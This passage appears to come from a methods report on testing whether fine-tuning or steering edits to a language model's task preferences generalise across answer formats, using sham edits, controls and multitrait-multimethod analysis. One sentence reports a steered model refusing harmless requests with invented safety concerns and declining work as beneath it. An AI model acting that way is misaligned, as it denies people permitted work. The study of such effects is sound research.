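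Changing even one feature of a test can change the result. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) separately varied whether models compared or rated, whether they had to reason, how the rating scale looked and how the prompt framed the task, and found that such choices affected the models' apparent cultural values. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the answer format often reversed the order of three small models. The paper suggests that instruction tuning may teach a model separate habits for separate formats. If so, an attempt to edit a preference could change the model's answers in one format but not in others. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 dilemmas from Korean into English moved eight models' choice probabilities by about .20 on average, although Claude Opus remained less decided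 than Claude Haiku in both languages.

The next table scores six methods on the features they share with the A/B training questions above. A 1 means the method shares the feature, ½ that it shares part of it, and 0 that it does not. For consequences, 1 means the answer has none, as in training. Open-ended action is a "free time" setting, also used by Wang and colleagues, in which the model has a command line, web search and up to ten turns to do whatever it chooses.

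| Method | Response form | Kind of judgement | Items and wording | Role | Scorer | Conversation | Consequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6½ |
| Ranking | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5½ |
| Rating | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Choose-then-perform | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Free text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
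| Open-ended action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are judgements, and another researcher might change some of them by half a point. For example, rating gets ½ for response form because the model still answers with one symbol from a short list. Self-prediction is barely a separate method from forced choice, which fits the .99 correlation between the two in Hung's study.

In choose-then-perform, the model still begins by writing A or B, so the test is weaker than it may seem. A model that has only learned to write the letter beside the creative option will write that letter here too and then do the task, and the editor will see a change in a choice the model has to act on. A change tied to the training format should leave such choices unaffected only if they don't use the trained letters. A simple fix is to describe both tasks without labels, tell the model to do one of them,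 and have a program recognise whether the output is metaphors or a sorted list. The model still has to do the task it chooses, but it no longer writes a letter, which brings the total down to about 3.

A method can also seem to change the format more but still use the trained letter. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of the A/B preference question. In one, the model may answer only with a letter. In the other, it reasons at length and then ends with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". An edit to the letters could affect both versions.

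Rating and choose-then-perform have the same total but overlap with training on different features, so the total is only a rough guide. The editor should also check that at least one of the chosen methods scores 0 on each feature. Rating scores 0 on the kind of judgement, and choose-then-perform scores 0 on consequences. Adding free text covers the remaining features except role and conversation, which need a method closer to open-ended action.

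### Keeping the preference the same

A method can differ from training so much that it no longer measures the edited preference. A model would probably never sort words in a free-time session, before or after the edit, so the session could not show that the model now avoids repetitive work. Campbell and Fiske require methods to suit the trait as well as to differ, though they think this rarely leaves only one procedure. The editor can put all six kinds of task into the session as files and let the model open and complete whichever it chooses. This raises the score for items to ½, but the session now offers a choice between creative and repetitive work.

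Before writing any prompts, it helps for the editor to fix the wording of each task's description, the amount of work and who benefits, and then insert the same text into every method's template. *Mind the Gap* did something similar by comparing the same pairs of values through five templates, although these differed only in phrasing. When content changes along with form, as it did for the free answers in the *STONIC* study, a disagreement between methods is hard to interpret.

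Using new tasks can reduce the overlap with the training format without changing the preference being tested. If the edit concerns creative work in general, it should also affect tasks not used in training, such as inventing a name for a café or copying out a list of numbers.

If the budget allows, the editor can also change one feature at a time, asking the model first to answer with a letter, then to name the task, and then to do the task without announcing its choice. If the effect of the edit disappears when the model gives a name instead of a letter, the change in response format caused the difference. Methods less similar to training will usually need more repetitions. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, open-ended answers were the most natural format but the hardest to measure, because they showed weaker signs of bias and a model had to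 label them.

### Checking for shared errors

Two methods can use different formats and still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five open-weight models judge which of two responses was better. Each model did this once by comparing the responses directly and once by rating them and comparing the ratings. On the main dataset, errors correlated just as strongly between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style (difference 0.000, 95% interval −.014 to .014). Judging text differs from stating a preference, and misreading a response would affect both kinds of answer. Still, the result is a good reason to test whether methods are independent instead of assuming it from the table.

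The correlations between different traits in a multitrait-multimethod matrix provide a rough check on whether two methods share method variance. In the school example, these correlations are .09 to .22 between the questionnaire and the teachers' ratings, but .32 to .43 between the teachers' and parents' ratings. The traits are the same in both comparisons, so the higher values suggest that the teachers' and parents' ratings share method variance. An editor who measures control preferences can make the same comparison.

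A more direct check correlates the methods' errors. Nobody can look up the right answer for most preferences, but the preference between two wordings of the same task must be zero. For example, "Sort twenty words from A to Z" and "put twenty words in alphabetical order" are the same task, so any steady preference between them is an error of the method. The editor can write 40 such pairs, run them through each method on the unedited model, and correlate the resulting differences. A high correlation means that wording affects both methods in the same way. With 40 pairs the check will find only strong overlap, since an observed correlation of .3 has a 95% interval from about −.01 to .56.

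Another source of shared error is a habit of answering toward one end of a scale, or with one label, whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this habit with a personality questionnaire in which agreement sometimes means more of a trait and sometimes less. A real trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the habit moves them in the same direction. For a preference, this gives

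preference = (forward − reversed) / 2

habit = (forward + reversed) / 2 − midpoint

where "forward" and "reversed" are the average answers to each kind of item, and the preference is measured from the midpoint of the scale. Suppose a model gives 4.5 out of 5 to "I would rather write metaphors than sort words" and 3.5 to "I would rather sort words than write metaphors". The preference is 0.5 and the habit is 1.0. The forward item alone would have put the preference at 1.5 above the midpoint.

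Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences among 56 models on the questionnaire to the habit, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences among people. Most of the models were open-weight with up to 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models tended to have a weaker habit. An editor can include reversed items in every instrument and calculate the strength of the habit on each. If the models with a strong habit on one instrument also have a strong habit on another, the two instruments share an error.

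The last check is to train a harmless format habit on purpose. The editor fine-tunes a copy of the model on A/B questions about pairs of random numbers, where the right answer always has an asterisk. The editor then puts asterisks on a random half of the tasks in every instrument and measures how much the marked tasks gain. If they gained 1.5 standard deviations in the A/B format, 1.4 in choose-then-perform and 0.1 in ranking, agreement between the first two would be weak evidence that a change is general, while ranking would be a useful test. A large gain in ranking would be ambiguous, because the training might have taught the model that an asterisk means "recommended", which could carry over to any format. The check also can't be run on prompts that list no tasks.

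### The effective number of methods

Correlated errors reduce what each additional method is worth. Suppose that k methods each give a score equal to the true preference plus an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two methods correlate at r. The error of the average score then has variance

(kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n methods with independent errors has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of methods:

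n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Four methods whose errors correlate at .8 count as 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2, independent methods. Two methods whose errors correlate at .2 count as about 1.7, which is more than the four. As the number of methods grows, the number of independent methods they count as approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. With r at .8, no number of methods would count as more than 1.25.

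Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and the majority answer from 100 people was treated as correct. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

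Changing only the prompt may add very little independent evidence. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at .53 between judges from the same model family and .34 between judges from different families, and 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of .49 to .71 between judges. At those correlations, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.0 to 1.4 independent judges. Errors could be even more alike in a preference test, because its methods all question the same model, while these panels consist of different models.

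The r in the formula is the correlation between the methods' errors, not their scores. Two methods whose scores correlate at .8 because both measure the preference well should not be discounted for it. The formula also assumes a plain average, which works poorly when some methods are much more closely related than others. Closely related methods should instead be averaged first and counted as one. Suppose the errors of three letter-based methods correlate at .9 with each other and at zero with those of a fourth method. The average correlation is .45, so a plain average of the four counts as 1.7 independent methods. If the editor first averages the three and then gives that average and the fourth method equal weight, they count as about 2.1.

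Kohli checks for such clusters by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is largest when one shared pattern dominates the errors. In this example the result is 1.4, and its difference from 1.7 is a sign that the correlations are unequal. For Kohli's own panel, the two figures are nearly equal (2.16 and 2.18). Hossain and colleagues add that errors confined to a small group of judges can lower the average correlation even while making majority decisions less reliable.

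Repeating the same instruments does not solve the problem either. Hung estimated how well a model's distinctive ranking of outcomes would reproduce with a fresh set of instruments and repetitions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five instruments and five repetitions of each, the figure was .35. Doubling the repetitions would raise it to only .38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to .52. Reaching .80 would take about 38 instruments. These projections assume new instruments would be as varied as the original five, so ten versions of forced choice would do worse.

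### Separate scorers and a reserved instrument

Some edits use a scorer during training, such as a reward model, which is a network trained to rate answers so that further training can reinforce the better ones. The edited model learns to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, including answers it overrates. If the same scorer grades the free-text test, its mistakes will look like evidence of a changed preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested was biased by the position of the answer, with free-form answers as well as multiple choice. A reward model used to score a free-text test can therefore reintroduce position bias.

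Switching to another company's model may not make a scorer's errors independent enough, and a more independent scorer is worth having only if it is also reasonably accurate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, errors correlated at .42 between leading models from different providers and at .40 among Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and small open-weight models, the correlation was only .07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small judges were right much less often.

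Simple counts avoid judges' errors but have their own. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, word count correlated at .87 with model judges' ratings of verbosity but at only .44 with people's. A count of refusal phrases correlated at −.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, so using it to measure guardedness would have given results in the wrong direction. A count is safest when it directly records the behaviour of interest, such as how many sorting files the model completed.

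The editor will probably try many versions of the edit and keep the one that does best. This favours versions that happen to score well on the instruments, even if none of the instruments is used in training. If 20 versions had no effect on an instrument, the best of them would still score about 1.9 standard errors above zero on average. The editor should therefore keep at least one instrument out of the edit's development entirely.

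In the running example, the editor could use ratings, free text and the unlabelled choice of work during development, and reserve the session with task files. For every feature in the table, at least one of these methods has a 0, and the reserved method differs most from training. The editor should still test it on the unedited model, like the other methods, and decide in advance how to score it. After that, it can be used only once. If it shows no change and the editor revises the edit in response, the method has become part of development, and the revised edit will need a different reserved method.

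## How is the matrix applied to a change rather than a standing preference?

Campbell and Fiske compared many people at one time. An editor compares one model before and after an edit, so each cell of the matrix has to hold a change instead of a correlation. The editor measures the target and control preferences by every method, makes the edit, and measures them all again. Convergence now means that every method shows a change in the target preference, and discrimination means that the control preferences stay the same.

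Suppose the target is a preference for creative over repetitive tasks. One control could be a preference for short over long tasks, which the edit might change by accident if the creative tasks in training tend to be short. Another could be a preference for tasks about animals over tasks about vehicles, which has no obvious link to the edit. Measuring all three preferences with each of the five methods gives 15 scores for each version of the model.

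*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which adapts the matrix to language models, writes an observed change as

Δ_observed = Δ_trait + Δ_method + ε

where ε is random error. The paper has in mind changes that appear when someone paraphrases or translates a prompt, but the equation suits an edit equally well. Repeating the measurements reduces ε. Before-and-after scores alone can't separate the other two terms, because fine-tuning on thousands of A/B questions about any subject could make a model more decisive, or fonder of the letter A.

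Psychologists have applied the matrix to change in people. Geiser, Eid and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing true change in longitudinal multitrait-multimethod studies*, reanalysed depression and anxiety scores for 906 American children, reported by the children and their parents on three occasions. They estimated the changes with measurement error removed, then applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to them. Children and parents agreed poorly about change in depression and anxiety. The child's sex predicted anxiety in the children's own reports but not in their parents', so the conclusion about sex would have depended on who was asked.

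Without such a correction, agreement about change looks even worse, because subtraction removes the stable part of a score and keeps the error from both occasions. If a score is equally reliable and equally variable on both occasions, then

reliability of change = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

where ρ is the reliability on each occasion and r is the correlation between occasions. With ρ at .8 and r at .7, the reliability of the change is only .33. Two methods with this reliability would show a correlation of about .33 between their task-by-task changes even if the true changes agreed perfectly. Averages over many tasks suffer much less from this problem, so an editor should look at those first. The editor also has an advantage over anyone who studies children, since the unedited model doesn't grow up in the meantime. The editor can keep a copy and run both versions side by side.

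### A sham edit in the same format

To find out what the training format does by itself, the editor can make a sham edit, similar to a placebo, by fine-tuning another copy of the model on irrelevant content in the same template. For example, the questions could offer a triangle and a hexagon, and the right answer could always be the shape with more sides.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) sets strict requirements for such controls. A control must match the real training in its prompts, answer vocabulary, number of examples, data order, optimizer and amount of updating, and differ only in which answer goes with which prompt. The default method is to shuffle the answers. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) used a similar control on small programming models, with 1,964 real training pairs and 1,964 mismatched ones.

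A sham edit that shuffles the answers keeps the tasks the same, but it can still change the preference. Ordinary fine-tuning on random letters pushes the model toward 50–50 on every pair. Suppose the unedited model picks the creative task 70% of the time, the edit raises this to 90%, and the sham lowers it to 50%. Compared with the sham, the edit appears to have added 40 percentage points when it added 20. Direct preference optimization is safer because its objective scores the model relative to the original, and random answers don't push that score consistently in either direction. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports such a control, with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. On about 190 held-out pairs, the control favoured the better answer 51% of the time by this relative score, compared with 65% and 74% for two runs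 with the correct labels. Those two runs used different random seeds and data samples, and the gap between them is a reason to train each version more than once.

Sham edits usually change little, but not always. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies how fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can make a model misbehave more broadly. All but one of its harmful datasets have a matched control with the same prompts, domain and format but different answers. Training on the secure-code control changed Ministral-3-14B by an average of .275, while no other control produced an average change above .090. A sham edit that doesn't change one model may therefore still change another.

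The change to report is the edit's effect minus the sham's, in units of the standard deviation (SD) of the unedited model's item scores:

net change = [(edited − unedited) − (sham − unedited)] / SD = (edited − sham) / SD

The unedited score cancels out of the numerator, but the editor still needs it to see whether the sham score changed and to calculate the SD.

Other kinds of edit need other shams. For steering, a natural sham is a random direction of the same strength. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, derived a direction from Gemma-3-27B's own choices between tasks. When they added it to the activations on the first task and subtracted it on the second, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% at the most negative strength to 99% at the most positive. A random direction had no effect. For a system prompt,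 the sham can be a bland instruction. On 200 tasks, the same model's utilities under "You are a helpful assistant" correlated at .975 with its utilities under no system prompt.

### Can every method register a change?

If free text doesn't change after an edit, either the preference hasn't changed in general or the free-text instrument can't detect such changes. A positive control helps tell these apart. Before each question, the editor tells the unedited model something like "You love creative work and find repetitive work tedious" and checks that the scores rise. Gilg and colleagues used instructions such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", which shifted the model's choices of tasks involving cheese. In a subtler version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character found talks on AI fascinating or painfully dull. In a neutral version, the character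 collected vintage postcards instead, which controls for the effect of adding any interest.

If the instruction raises the free-text score by 1.1 SD and the edit doesn't raise it at all, the edit's zero is informative. It would mean little if the instruction had raised the score by only 0.1 SD. A blunt instruction may produce obedience or role-play without changing the underlying preference, but this is acceptable when the aim is to test the method. The bigger risk is that a method detects a blunt instruction but misses a modest edit, so it helps to try a weaker wording too, such as "You slightly prefer creative work". If no method responds, the instruction itself has probably failed, as the long rankings of values in *Mind the Gap* often did.

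The edited model needs this check as well, because fine-tuning can impair its ability to answer in other formats. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained models to answer structural mechanics questions with rankings, numbers or yes/no, then tested them all on rankings. In two cases, a trained model scored below the untrained one. Both deficits disappeared when two worked examples preceded each question, while the untrained model's score barely changed, so the trained models had evidently had trouble with the answer format. Training a preference edit on single-letter answers could likewise impair the model's use of rankings or prose, making the preference change appear limited to the trained format. To check for this, the editor can give every version of the model worked examples with neutral content, and give the edited model the opposite instruction, to love repetitive work. An instruction in the same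 direction as the edit might have little visible effect, because the edit may already have pushed the scores near the top of the scale.

Unusable answers can also look like a change in preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each unusable answer as half a vote for each option. This is reasonable for a single measurement, but it can mislead when comparing versions. If a model picks creative tasks 80% of the time and an edit makes 30% of its answers unusable, its score falls to 71% (0.7 × 80% + 15%), even though it still picks creative tasks in 80% of its usable answers. The editor should report the share of usable answers for every method and every version.

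Hung ran into this problem with two of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1, which have the same base weights and differ only in post-training. Their rankings of the 15 outcomes correlated at just .05. This could mean that post-training changed the preferences, but Hermes's ranking may also be mostly noise. Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the questions, and its ranking correlated at no more than .26 with any other model's. Hung doesn't treat the result as established.

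*Why Steering Works* (2026) separates a change in preference from a loss of competence by looking at the probabilities of two matched answers. In the running example,

preference = log [P(creative answer) / P(repetitive answer)]

competence = P(creative answer) + P(repetitive answer)

and the paper puts competence on a log-odds scale too. Suppose the two probabilities are .60 and .30 before an edit and .20 and .05 after it. The preference has doubled, from 0.69 to 1.39, but competence has fallen from .90 to .25, and the model now mostly produces something other than an answer. Few editors would call this a success.

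Strong steering can also make a score hard to interpret. In Gilg and colleagues' examples, the model's self-rated willingness rose from 0 to 12 on a scale of 1 to 10. With strong negative steering, it refused harmless requests by inventing safety concerns, and with strong positive steering, it turned down work as beneath it. A count of completed tasks could therefore have fallen in both directions.

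### Repeating the edit in another format

The editor can also start again from the unedited model and train the same preference in a different format, such as ratings, so that pairwise choice becomes an untrained method. Pairwise choices should still change if the first edit was general, but if it was tied to its format, the large change will probably now appear in the ratings. The comparison also helps explain why some methods show little change. If costly choice changes little whichever format the editor trains, the cause is more likely to be the method itself, or a weak effect on action, than how much the method differs from one particular training format.

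This comparison is fair only if models learn equally well from both formats. In *OraclePhys*, models trained on rankings learned a full ordering, those trained on numbers learned part of it, and those trained on yes/no answers learned nothing detectable, because the answers contained different amounts of information about the ordering. Ratings and pairwise choices differ in the same way, so the editor should adjust the amount of training until both edits produce about the same change, each measured in its own format.

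The full design has seven versions of the model.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unedited | Starting point, standard deviations and reliabilities |
| Edited with pairwise choices | The edit itself |
| Sham edit with pairwise choices | Effect of training in that format |
| Unedited, told to prefer creative work | Whether each method can register a change |
| Edited, told to prefer repetitive work | Whether each method still works after the edit |
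| Edited with ratings | Whether the pattern depends on the training format |
| Sham edit with ratings | Effect of training on ratings |

At 15 scores per version, there are 105 scores in total. An editor who can't collect them all could leave out the two versions trained on ratings. But without the sham edit or the instruction to prefer creative work, neither a rise nor a zero would be easy to interpret.

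### Three invented edits

The numbers in the next table are invented. They are changes measured in SDs, after subtracting the sham's effect. Edits 1 and 2 trained the model on pairwise choices, and Edit 3 trained it on ratings. In the rating method, the model rates how strongly it agrees with statements such as "I would rather write metaphors than sort words".

| Method | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 |
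|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Rating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ranking | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Free text | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Costly choice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Control preferences | Near zero on every method | Near zero on every method | 0.8 in ratings, zero elsewhere |

A simple summary is the transfer ratio, the average change on the untrained methods divided by the change on the trained one. For Edit 1 it is

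[(0.9 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4] / 1.4 = 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57

and for Edit 2 it is

[(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.0 + 0.1) / 4] / 1.6 = 0.175 / 1.6 = 0.11

Edit 1 looks like a general change because the target rises on every method, including costly choice, while the controls stay the same. The target rises most in pairwise choice, by 1.4, so some of that rise probably comes from the training format. Quoting only the 1.4 would exaggerate the change in preference.

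Edit 2's effect looks tied to the training format, where it did better than Edit 1. Its change of 0.5 in ranking is weak evidence of anything more general, because ranking shares most of its features with the pairwise questions. Without ranking, Edit 2's ratio drops from 0.11 to 0.04, while Edit 1's drops only from 0.57 to 0.52. The ratio therefore depends on the choice of methods as well as on the edit, and an editor could inflate it by adding methods that closely resemble the training format.

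The ratio also hides differences between formats. Suppose another edit also produced a change of 1.4 in pairwise choice, with 1.1 in ratings, 1.2 in rankings, 0.9 in free text and 0.0 in costly choice. Its ratio would be 0.57, the same as for Edit 1, but the zero in costly choice would suggest a learned self-description. The ratio is also unstable when the change in the trained format is small, because dividing by it mostly magnifies noise.

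For Edit 3, the ratio is 0.0 / 0.8 = 0. The target scores alone would look like another format-bound change, but the control preferences also rose by 0.8, which doesn't fit a change in the preference for creative work, even one limited to a single format. The model has probably learned to agree more readily with whatever it rates. Training could easily teach this if the statements always favoured creative work and the right response was always to agree.

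### How unreliability shrinks a change

Free text and costly choice show the smallest changes in Edit 1, but they may also be the noisiest methods. Random error doesn't change the expected difference between the edited model and the sham. It does widen the spread of the item scores, and the spread is the unit of measurement. Because reliability ρ is a share of variance, the observed SD is the error-free SD divided by √ρ, and

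observed change = error-free change × √ρ

A free-text change of 0.7 SD with a reliability of .49 becomes 0.7 / √.49 = 1.0 after correction. Because only one measure is involved, the formula uses one reliability rather than the two used to correct a correlation. That reliability must be calculated from the same item scores as the SD.

Suppose the reliabilities are .90 for pairwise choice, .80 for rating and ranking, and .49 for free text and costly choice. The corrected changes are as follows.

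| | Pairwise | Rating | Ranking | Free text | Costly choice | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 1.48 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Edit 2 | 1.69 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Noise caused much of the apparent difference between methods for Edit 1. The correction barely changes the results for Edit 2, because zero stays zero when multiplied and 0.1 times 1.4 is only 0.14. The correction also increases the uncertainty in each figure, so running more repetitions is better than applying a large correction.

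### When the response scale moves

Different methods can have different zero points. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* examined ratings of children by mothers, fathers and teachers, and found that the teachers' average on one trait could not be compared directly with the parents' because their zero points differed. Subtracting the pre-edit score from the post-edit score removes such a difference if it is constant. But if the edit moves the zero point, as it seems to have done in Edit 3, the shift will look like a change in preference.

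Researchers who evaluate training programmes for people know this problem. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three types of change. In *alpha change*, the thing measured really changes and the scale stays the same. In *beta change*, respondents also recalibrate part of the scale, so that a 4 no longer means what it did. In *gamma change*, they redefine the concept itself. An edit that only moved the scale, like Edit 3, would be recalibration without real change.

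Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, tested ways to detect these shifts on 110 students who rated their instructor twice. Between the ratings, 49 of them sat an exam, while the other 61 gave their second rating in the class before it. The second time, the students also rated how they had felt in the first week. A gap between this recollection and their original rating suggests that they had recalibrated the scale. On most of the dimensions, the students remembered the course more favourably than they had rated it at the time, but this was equally true of those who hadn't yet sat the exam. On student interest, recalibration was even greater in the group that hadn't sat it. Without that group for comparison, the recalibration would have been wrongly attributed to the exam. Two of the three techniques produced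 reasonably similar results and the third produced rather different ones, so the findings also depend on the technique used.

Reversed statements help show whether an edit changed a model's preference or its habit of agreeing. If agreement rises by 0.8 with both the forward and the reversed statement, the habit has shifted by 0.8 and the preference hasn't changed. If agreement rises by 0.8 with the forward statement but falls by 0.8 with the reversed one, the stated preference has changed and the habit hasn't. Asking the edited model to recall its earlier view would be useless, because it has no record of how it answered before the edit.

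With many preferences, the editor can check for the habit through a correlation. Meyer and colleagues point out that across respondents

Cov(forward, reversed) = σ²_habit − σ²_trait

so a positive correlation between average answers to the two kinds of statement means that response habits vary more than the trait does. The same algebra applies to changes across preferences. If forward and reversed scores mostly rise and fall together after an edit, the scale has moved more than the preferences have.

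An edit that makes all of a model's ratings more extreme is harder to spot than one that raises them all. Suppose every rating's distance from the midpoint grows by half. A target preference of 1.0 becomes 1.5, which looks like a gain, but a control preference of zero stays at zero and doesn't reveal the problem. At least one control should therefore be about as strong as the target was before the edit. If that control grows by the same amount as the target, the edit has probably changed how decisively the model answers.

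Redefinition requires a different check. The edited model might agree more strongly that it likes "creative work" because it now counts alphabetical sorting as creative, while it still favours the same tasks. The editor can ask both versions of the model to classify the tasks. The editor can also build the other instruments from descriptions of particular tasks, so that their scores don't depend on what the model means by "creative".

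## How are general and format-bound change separated statistically?

A statistical analysis needs a table of scores with one column per method and one row per case. In Campbell and Fiske's tables, each row represented a person. An edit study can use three kinds of row, and the meaning of a correlation between two columns depends on which kind it uses.

| Rows | What a correlation between two methods' changes shows | What the result extends to |
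|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to one edited model | Whether the tasks that moved most in one method also moved most in the other | New tasks for the same copy of the model |
| Separately trained copies of one model | Whether the copies that changed most in one method also changed most in the other | New runs of the same training |
| Different models given the same edit | Whether the models that responded most in one method also responded most in the other | Other models |

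None of these correlations reflects the average change. If an edit raised every copy by exactly 0.8 on every method, the change would be fully general, but there would be nothing to correlate because the copies would not differ in how much they changed. The editor therefore also has to look at the averages.

A table with one row per model can be long but contain little information. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at .92 or more, so those four would fail any test of discrimination across models. Models may differ more in their responses to an edit than in their baseline personality scores, but models from one family will still not be fully independent cases.

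Asking the same copy again doesn't add rows, because a thousand answers from one copy are all measurements of a single case. Pairing the first rating with the first free-text answer, the second with the second and so on will give a correlation close to zero even if one preference determines both, because each answer is sampled independently.

Extra answers can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the change in preference varies between copies trained in the same way, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and sampling adds an error of 0.05 to each copy's score. With only one copy, the uncertainty about the training's effect is √(0.3² + 0.05²) = 0.304. Collecting ten times as many answers from that copy would cut the sampling error to 0.016 but the total only to 0.300, so it would give a more precise score for that copy but almost no more information about how another copy would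 change.

### What counts as the general part

For row i and method m, the earlier equation for an observed change becomes

Δ_im = G_i + S_im + ε_im

where G is the general change and S is the change specific to the method. A format-bound edit has a G near zero and a large S in the trained format. Even without the random error ε, the data don't show where G ends and S begins. Adding 0.5 to G and subtracting 0.5 from every S leaves all the observed changes exactly as they were.

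The analyst has to choose a definition of general change. It can be either the change measured by one chosen method or the average change across methods.

### A factor model with one reference method

Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, takes the first option. The analyst picks a reference method, and its error-free score becomes the trait. Applied to changes, the model for every other method is

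change in method m = μ_m + λ_m × (error-free change in the reference) + M_m + error

Here μ is a constant, λ is the slope and M is a method factor, an unobserved variable inferred from the correlations. M contains the systematic variation in method m that can't be predicted from the reference. The reference has no method factor, so there is one fewer method factor than there are methods. The reliable variance of each method splits into *consistency*, the share that the reference predicts, and *method specificity*, the share that it doesn't.

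Eid designed the model for scores at a single point in time. *Multitrait-multimethod change modelling* (Geiser, Eid and colleagues, 2010) extended it to changes in scores, with measurement error removed, so that researchers can compare the change measured by a reference method with the change measured by the others.

In *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple-Indicator Multimethod-Multioccasion Data*, Geiser, Hintz and colleagues analysed mothers' and fathers' reports of inattention in 805 Spanish children over three years, using the mothers' reports as the reference. Between two thirds and three quarters of the error-free variance in the fathers' reports was shared with the mothers' reports, and the rest was specific to the fathers.

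Before comparing averages, they checked that each question kept the same slope on the trait and the same intercept from year to year. The intercept is the answer expected when the trait is at zero. An editor with several instruments per method could run the same check before and after an edit. If only one instrument's intercept shifted, that would suggest the edit had moved that instrument's scale.

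### Why the reference should be an untrained method

The reference format has no method factor, so anything peculiar to it counts as part of the trait. If the trained format is the reference, habits the model learned in that format are wrongly counted as general change.

Suppose that, across separately trained copies, the general change has a variance of 1 and the trained format, pairwise choice, adds a specific change with a variance of 3. Ratings and costly choices reflect only the general change, and there is no random error. If pairwise choice is the reference, ratings have a consistency of 1/4. The statistical model then wrongly attributes the other 75% of their variance to something specific to ratings, and does the same for costly choices, even though the two agree perfectly. If costly choice is the reference, ratings have a consistency of 1, and the model correctly attributes 75%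 of the variance in pairwise choice to that format.

The method factor can still miss a format-bound change. Method factors have a mean of zero, so if training adds the same amount to every copy's pairwise score, that amount goes into the constant μ. In the invented Edit 1, pairwise choice changed by 1.4 and costly choice by 0.6. With a slope of 1, μ would be 0.8, and the method factor could have no variance. Both of Eid's worked examples use data with the averages removed, which is harmless there but would hide this effect in an edit study.

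Geiser and colleagues recommend using the method that researchers trust most as the reference, or else the one whose contrast with the others interests them most. For an edited language model, that is probably a test in which the model must give something up to get what it chooses, and which doesn't use the answer letters from training. The test should also have detected a change when the unedited model was told to prefer creative work. In one example, Eid instead kept the reference that gave the best fit in both random halves of the sample. Researchers testing an edit shouldn't choose the reference this way, because the format used in training might fit best.

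### When factor models ask too much of the data

A more symmetrical model gives every method its own factor, but it often fails to produce a usable solution. The estimation may not converge, or it may produce impossible values such as negative variances. If all the loadings are equal, the model has no unique solution however much data there is. Eid's model avoids this by dropping one factor, but it still needs more than two traits or more than two methods unless the analyst adds restrictions. According to Marsh and colleagues, experts still disagree about which version is best.

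Even a model with a unique solution needs enough rows. For three preferences and five methods, Eid's model has 51 free parameters with the averages left out:

- 12 slopes on the reference and 12 loadings on the method factors
- 12 variances and covariances among the traits and the method factors
- 15 error variances

In *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods*, Koch, Schultze and colleagues (2014) simulated 116,000 data sets for a related but more complicated model. They recommend at least as many cases as free parameters, and at least five raters per case when the raters are interchangeable. By that rough standard, an editor would have to train 51 copies, and a sham for each.

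Using tasks as rows doesn't solve the problem. Each task has one score per method, not one for each of the three preferences, because a preference for creative work is itself a comparison between tasks. The editor could fit a smaller model to the tasks, with one score per task and several instruments for each method, much as Geiser and colleagues did with a single trait, but the result would describe only one copy.

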